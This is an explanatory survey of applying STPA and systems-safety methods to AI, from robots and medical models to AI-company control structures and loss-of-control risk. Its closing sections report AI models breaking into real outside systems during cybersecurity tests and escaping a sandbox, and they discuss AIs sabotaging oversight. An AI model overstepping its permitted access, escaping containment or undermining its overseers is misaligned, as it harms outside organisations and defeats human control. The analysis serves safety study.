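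A warehouse robot, like a self-driving car, needs learned components to recognise what is around it, whereas conventional instruments can measure an aircraft's speed and altitude. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, applied STPA to such a robot at Amazon Robotics. In most of the resulting scenarios, the process model is wrong but no part is broken. In one, the network fails to recognise workers in yellow vests because its training did not prepare it for them. In another, a change in lighting reduces the network's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without setting off an alarm.

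Negri proposes a supervisor program that slows the robot when it detects unfamiliar inputs or declining accuracy. At the time of the presentation, Amazon had not scheduled the pilot. One requirement is that the network detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios, which would still allow it to miss 1,000 of them. STPA can make the question Leveson and Thomas asked in 2023 more specific by showing where detection matters, but engineers still need evidence that the network detects people well enough.

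### Training teams and wider losses

People make some dangerous decisions long before a system is in use. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) used STPA to examine both learned systems and the people who build them. They studied an early warning system for sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning program that controls insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each, they drew three control diagrams covering stages from data collection to use.

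In the sepsis project, for example, the team preparing the data could include clinical variables that reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection. A model trained on them might predict sepsis well in old records but give little warning to a doctor who does not yet suspect it. Engineers who examined only the finished alarm and the doctor using it could easily miss this. In STPA terms, the data team is a controller and the dataset is its controlled process.

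Rismani and colleagues considered physical harm, poor performance and social harm. The last two go beyond the usual scope of safety engineering and include the loss of a doctor's reputation, a patient's privacy or an artist's creativity. The researchers found that STPA needed few changes, and they wrote a guideline called PHASE based on their experience. Their study shows that people can apply STPA to these systems, but it doesn't show whether STPA finds more problems than other methods, because they did not compare it with any.

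Broadening the analysis can also make it less clear what counts as a hazard. They list a model that is "not interpretable" as a hazard, but Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the whole system. The model is only one component, although its opacity may contribute to a wrong diagnosis.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, show how fast a broad analysis can grow. They analyzed an app that recommends hiking trails through ChatGPT. With help from the language model GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

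The app had few safeguards to analyse, so they used the hazards to design new ones. A safeguard could prevent a hazard, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss, or reduce the harm. They then applied the later steps of STPA to their own design and found that they had added a monitoring dashboard without making sure anyone would look at it. They recommended automatic alerts and regular checks on the person responsible for the dashboard.

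Their choice of hazards shows that deciding which ones matter most still takes human judgement, even though a language model can produce a long list with little effort. They designed safeguards against poor personalisation, the lack of monitoring and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. The list also included recommending trails in hazardous conditions, which could kill a hiker, but they did not pursue that hazard in their example.

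### How well does STPA work?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes of accidents that those methods found, and many more. They developed STPA, so independent evidence would be more convincing, and the extra causes are useful only if they are real dangers. In a controlled experiment, 21 students applied STPA and two older methods to systems such as train doors and anti-lock brakes. Such an experiment cannot show how well experienced engineers would do on a large project.

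Google engineers first used STPA in 2020, according to slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for people who keep online services running. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), an article for the computing association USENIX, describes the kind of problem STPA can find. Google had a program that reduced a service's share of computing resources if the service was not using them all. In 2021, the program received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service and scheduled a cut for several weeks later. The delay was meant to give someone time to stop the cut, but the system notified nobody, and the cut caused a major outage when it took effect.

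The program had worked as designed, but it had received bad feedback. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that STPA has since helped Google anticipate similar problems in many systems. They report finding hundreds of loss scenarios, with each analysis taking some engineer-weeks. In another case, Thomas and colleagues report that 26 engineer-hours of work uncovered seven critical flaws in a design that was approved and ready to ship. They say that finding these flaws prevented a major regional outage.

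Their other claim is stronger evidence, because nobody can observe an outage that did not happen. They report several cases in which STPA identified flaws weeks before they caused major outages. But neither account includes the number of analyses that found nothing serious, or an estimate of what the same engineers would have found in an ordinary design review.

The analysis can take hours or weeks, depending on its depth. Three people spent about 50 hours altogether analysing a programme for selecting AI training materials, and described the result in *STPA for Program Management* (2025) as accurate but "not exhaustive". Bowers and Thomas held sessions totalling 11 days, including training, and recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis.

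Expertise is harder to supply. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw useful control diagrams. Google later developed a three-day course on the whole method. Only about half of those who registered for the first run attended, and most people who took the course did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

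Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, describe what can happen without that expertise. They audited a government project in which talented engineers had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system, with disappointing results. Of the 70 items on the auditors' worksheet, 57 scored zero, meaning the team had not addressed them, and none received full marks. The team had used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required work. It had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no plan for the analysis. The low scores are partly excusable because the auditors based their worksheet on an industry standard published only in March 2025.

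Thomas and Young argue that without the audit, people might have concluded that STPA does not work. They may be right about this project. But defenders of probabilistic risk assessment reply to Leveson in the same way, saying that she describes their method done badly. If successes count as evidence for STPA but failures are blamed on the team, no result can count against the method. The new standard could allow a fairer test if auditors score the quality of an analysis before anyone knows whether the system will have an accident.

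Even a well-executed analysis may be incomplete, so the SREcon slides go too far in describing STPA's output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". Analysts examine every command in the diagram in the same four ways, but they have to think of the contexts in which a command would be dangerous. They also decide what goes into the diagram, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values and assumptions affect the result. If analysts leave out a controller, such as the person who should check the wind before a drone takes off, the analysis will not cover that controller's decisions.

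## Extending the analysis to general-purpose AI and the companies that run it

Controllers are easy to overlook when a system includes a general-purpose AI model, one that people can use for many tasks. The model's behaviour depends on the company that trains it, the businesses that build products on it, the people who use those products and the regulators who oversee them. Leveson's 2020 column does not discuss such models, so those who apply her ideas to them have had to decide how many of these people and organisations to include in the analysis.

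### From the model to its users and institutions

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. Some also appear in the column, such as the difference between reliability and safety. Others concern organisations: operators' errors are a product of their working environment, systems tend to drift towards higher risk, and blame hinders learning from accidents.

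Dobbe treats an AI system as the software, the people involved and the institutions that set the rules. For example, engineers can adjust a crime-prediction program until its output meets a statistical test of fairness. But if officers continue to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, those arrests enter the records, and the next version of the program is trained on them. An engineer who tests only the program cannot find this problem, because it arises in the feedback loop between the program and the police.

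Dobbe advises designers to include any condition that contributes to accidents and they can at least partly control. Institutions must take responsibility for the rest. A controller needs a way to observe the process, a model of it, a way to act, and a goal that includes safety constraints.

Dobbe finds all of this lacking in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The system relied on illegitimate data and had no safeguards, and its design did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family. Dobbe argues that if the designers had treated the families' finances and health as part of the controlled process, they would have seen the need for a constraint against unjustified accusations.

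This explains the harm well, but Dobbe was writing after the scandal. A missing constraint is easy to name once everyone knows the outcome, as is a missing requirement after a software accident. The example does not show that an earlier analysis would have found the constraint.

Dobbe also calls large language models "unsafe by design", partly because developers struggle to set reasonable safety requirements for anything so flexible. The argument doesn't fully support that label. Nobody can show that a model is safe without such requirements, but whether it hurts anyone still depends on what it controls. Dobbe is more cautious about the remedy, calling it naive to expect Leveson's methods to transfer easily to AI. Whoever draws the control diagram also has power over the people in it, so Dobbe wants those at risk to help draw it.

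In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf discussed the same lack of limits. Engineers who build self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. General-purpose models had no such specification, and Khlaaf considered their risks impossible to assess without one.

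Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. Khlaaf treats alignment as a kind of requirement, because it concerns whether a system does what people want. Safety concerns the harm the system may do to others, even when it works as intended. This distinction follows Leveson's reasoning, but alignment still matters to safety. Like a faulty brake, a model that carries out its task without accounting for harm to outsiders can contribute to a hazard.

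### What counts as loss of control

Many people who worry about advanced AI fear a loss of control, but they define the term differently. The *International AI Safety Report* uses it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from Leveson's theory of accidents and defines the term much more broadly, as any case in which a system with controls violates its safety constraints.

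Barrett and colleagues examine how the characteristics of AI could cause trouble in each part of the control loop. An AI is a controller when it makes decisions about something else, and a controlled process when people train and supervise it. In their worked example, an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

The broad definition lets engineers learn from small failures without waiting for a catastrophe. But it would also cover the delivery drone that flew within 0.25 metres of a tree, which is not the kind of incident people fear from advanced AI. To distinguish such incidents from the ones people fear, analysts must also ask how serious the consequences are and whether anyone can still reverse them.

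Barrett and colleagues covered only a simple arrangement with one controller. They left out systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training, and controllers that combine people and AI. They did not address alignment, and wrote that nobody can yet have evidence about whether the framework would work for artificial general intelligence. These exclusions include many of the most worrying cases. Earlier in 2025, Simon Mylius had also applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable models.

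### A generic AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, widened the analysis to a whole company, an AI developer that uses an AI agent to write its software. Such an agent can change the company's code and perhaps the systems that train and test later models. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt these changes in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit makes this definition more useful than a general reference to broken constraints, because people may still be able to halt or reverse a change, but too late to prevent the harm.

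AI companies do not publish a single document showing who controls what, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic company. They drew on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on particular models, and Californian and European law. They then applied Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA for finding gaps in an early description of a system. If the documents did not show who carried out a control action or what feedback that controller received, the researchers recorded a gap rather than assuming a sensible arrangement.

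They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Four control actions had no named person or body responsible for them:

- maintaining the policy on who and what may access the company's systems
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

The risk assessments and quarterly summaries correspond to duties under Californian law, so outsiders could reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them. The documents also described technical controls, such as access restrictions and sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but not who writes the policies that these controls enforce. If a company grants a series of small exceptions, each may look reasonable, and there may be nobody responsible for judging their combined effect.

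Carlucci and colleagues also found a named authority that could widen deployment, by allowing temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but none that could narrow it. This finding overlaps with the missing authority to pause or restrict a model. It also depends partly on how one reads the documents, because the researchers' list of controllers includes an executive safety officer with authority over "scaling decisions", which could include a decision to scale back.

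The gap could still matter in an emergency. When Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to the same company, one unsafe control action was waiting too long to order an AI agent stopped. In one loss scenario, the responsible team recognises the danger, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. The delay would probably be even longer if staff did not know who could order a stop.

A third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. For example, a company may switch to a more capable model overnight while its safeguards remain set for the old one. Every part still works, but Carlucci and colleagues list this mismatch as a hazard.

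The analysts caution that they used only public records, so a company may have assigned a responsibility without disclosing it, and that other analysts could reasonably draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They did not rank the hazards by severity or likelihood because they had no operational data. The figure of 50 therefore reflects one team's reading of the public record and does not measure danger. Combining several companies' documents could also hide gaps, since one company's documents may cover a responsibility that another's leave out.

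The findings are most useful as questions for an auditor, and a company could answer some of them by naming the people responsible. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies publish summary figures on how their controls are working and give auditors the full data in confidence. Their analysis covers only the company itself. Deaths or wider damage to society would be losses at a higher level, and analyzing those would require a diagram that included governments and the public.

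### Four intrusions during tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to obtain hidden information from a fictional target. The model's instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet connection was open.

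Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the damage in the first three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which an early Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

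The control-loop reading below is this report's interpretation, not one of Anthropic's findings. It treats the open connection, the models' false beliefs about their surroundings, and their reckless pursuit of the task separately.

The open connection was a failure by the people running the tests. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, were controllers, and the test environment was their controlled process. The safety constraint was that a test must not affect real systems. Because of a misunderstanding between them, both companies had the wrong process model, in which the environment was sealed. Careful checks before the tests could have corrected that model.

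Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". The Therac-25, which lacked hardware safety circuits, had a similar weakness. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, and to tell the model which systems it may target.

It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In Leveson's terms, the old wording only added information to the AI's process model, and that information was wrong. The new wording is a safety constraint, which applies whether or not the AI has a connection.

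The models' false beliefs were not all alike. Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth, partly by rerunning the models from points in the original records with altered evidence:

| Model | How it interpreted its surroundings | What happened with different evidence or in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly stated that they were simulated | It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous |
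| Internal research model | Concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then realised that its target was real and stopped | In most reruns, it continued the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | It attacked significantly less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack |

Opus 4.7 was therefore mistaken about its permission, not about whether the target was real. Correcting its process model would probably have helped. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. This suggests that the decision rule was also at fault, since the model continued even when it recognised that it might be hurting someone.

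Anthropic's judgement changed during the investigation. In July, it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to its process model.

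The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributed the incidents to the evaluation supply chain rather than to four separate model failures, since the same partner had built all four tests. Anthropic also believes that the incidents would not have occurred in properly isolated environments. But the models contributed too. In a simulated version of its test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The difference must come largely from the models, because they faced the same kind of test.

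The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose first account was more favourable to its models than its second. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, agreed to investigate all four incidents.

The case supports Leveson's claim that safety depends on the whole system, but it shows why engineers must still examine the component. Isolation would have prevented these intrusions. A model that stopped when it detected signs of real harm would have provided protection when isolation failed.

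### No fixed controlled process

STPA assumes that analysts know what a controller controls. The A320's landing software acts on a known set of brakes, spoilers and thrust reversers, but a general-purpose model may draft a letter for one person and operate a company's computers for another. Critics can therefore object that nobody could list all its possible commands, let alone every context in which they would be dangerous.

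Khlaaf argues that developers and their customers should assess each intended use of a model separately, just as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Each assessment should specify the application, the people involved, the ways harm could arise, and the groups and assets that need protection. A wrong answer that is trivial in a game may be fatal in a hospital, so a separate assessment can reveal dangers that a general test score does not show.

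This is a good answer for a product with a narrow purpose, but a general-purpose model is harder to confine to its approved use than an aircraft. An airline cannot turn one type of aircraft into another by giving it new instructions, whereas a user can take the model outside its approved use by typing a different request. Something has to keep the model within its limits. Anthropic's tests were supposed to be limited to a fictional target and a sealed network. Analysts who took the seal for granted would have missed the hazard, but treating it as a safety constraint would have led them to ask who was responsible for maintaining it.

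Assessing each use separately also takes a lot of work. The analysis of a single hiking app began with more than a thousand hazards, and a popular model may have thousands of uses. Some hazards, such as safeguards that no longer match a model's abilities, do not belong to any one use. Developers would still need to analyse those at the company level, as Carlucci and colleagues did.

Khlaaf's method also scores each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity, which brings back the numbers Leveson distrusts. Khlaaf acknowledges that engineers cannot quantify new kinds of failure in machine learning as they can quantify failures in conventional equipment. The limits on use are more valuable than the scores because engineers can enforce a limit without knowing exactly how often the model fails.

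### When an AI acts on its controllers

Oliver Sourbut, a researcher at the Future of Life Foundation who previously worked on loss-of-control risks at the UK's AI Security Institute, raises another objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), a LessWrong essay named after Leveson's book. Developers and operators control an AI agent, managers oversee them, and regulators, courts and the public constrain the company. Sourbut argues that a capable AI could act on any of these levels above it.

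A general-purpose AI could influence politics, for example, or sabotage research that people rely on to keep it safe. Even ordinary automation of research could weaken oversight, because fewer employees would be able to notice and report problems. Sourbut sees loss of control as a series of such breaches, each of which can make the next easier. Regulators may respond too slowly, since safety standards can take years to change, as Leveson's book notes.

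An adversary, unlike a gust of wind, may seek out the one situation that a drone's designers forgot, which is a serious difficulty for hazard analysis. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from a system, from security, which protects a system from hostile surroundings. An AI that undermines its overseers does not fit this division, because the attacker is a component of the system. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of FRAM, which assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls.

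Control diagrams can still help defenders see what they need to protect, because an adversary might try to corrupt any command or piece of feedback in the diagram. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers can apply STPA to security as well as safety. But the diagram cannot show how well a safeguard would withstand a determined attack. To find out, engineers need people or other AI systems to try to defeat the safeguard.

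An AI can also affect its controllers without any hostile purpose. Carlucci and colleagues describe a coding agent whose work gradually becomes part of the standard by which people judge its later work. If the agent has a consistent bias, that bias may enter the tests that should detect it. Analysts can include this loop in a diagram without assuming that the agent has a plan.

The four Anthropic incidents are weak evidence for Sourbut's more hostile scenarios. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task, and the models went through a connection that people had left open. An incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 is closer to what Sourbut describes. According to Anthropic, several OpenAI models defeated a safeguard by breaking out of an isolated test environment, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.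 Analysts who draw the control diagram for such a model have to include the sandbox among the things it can act on.
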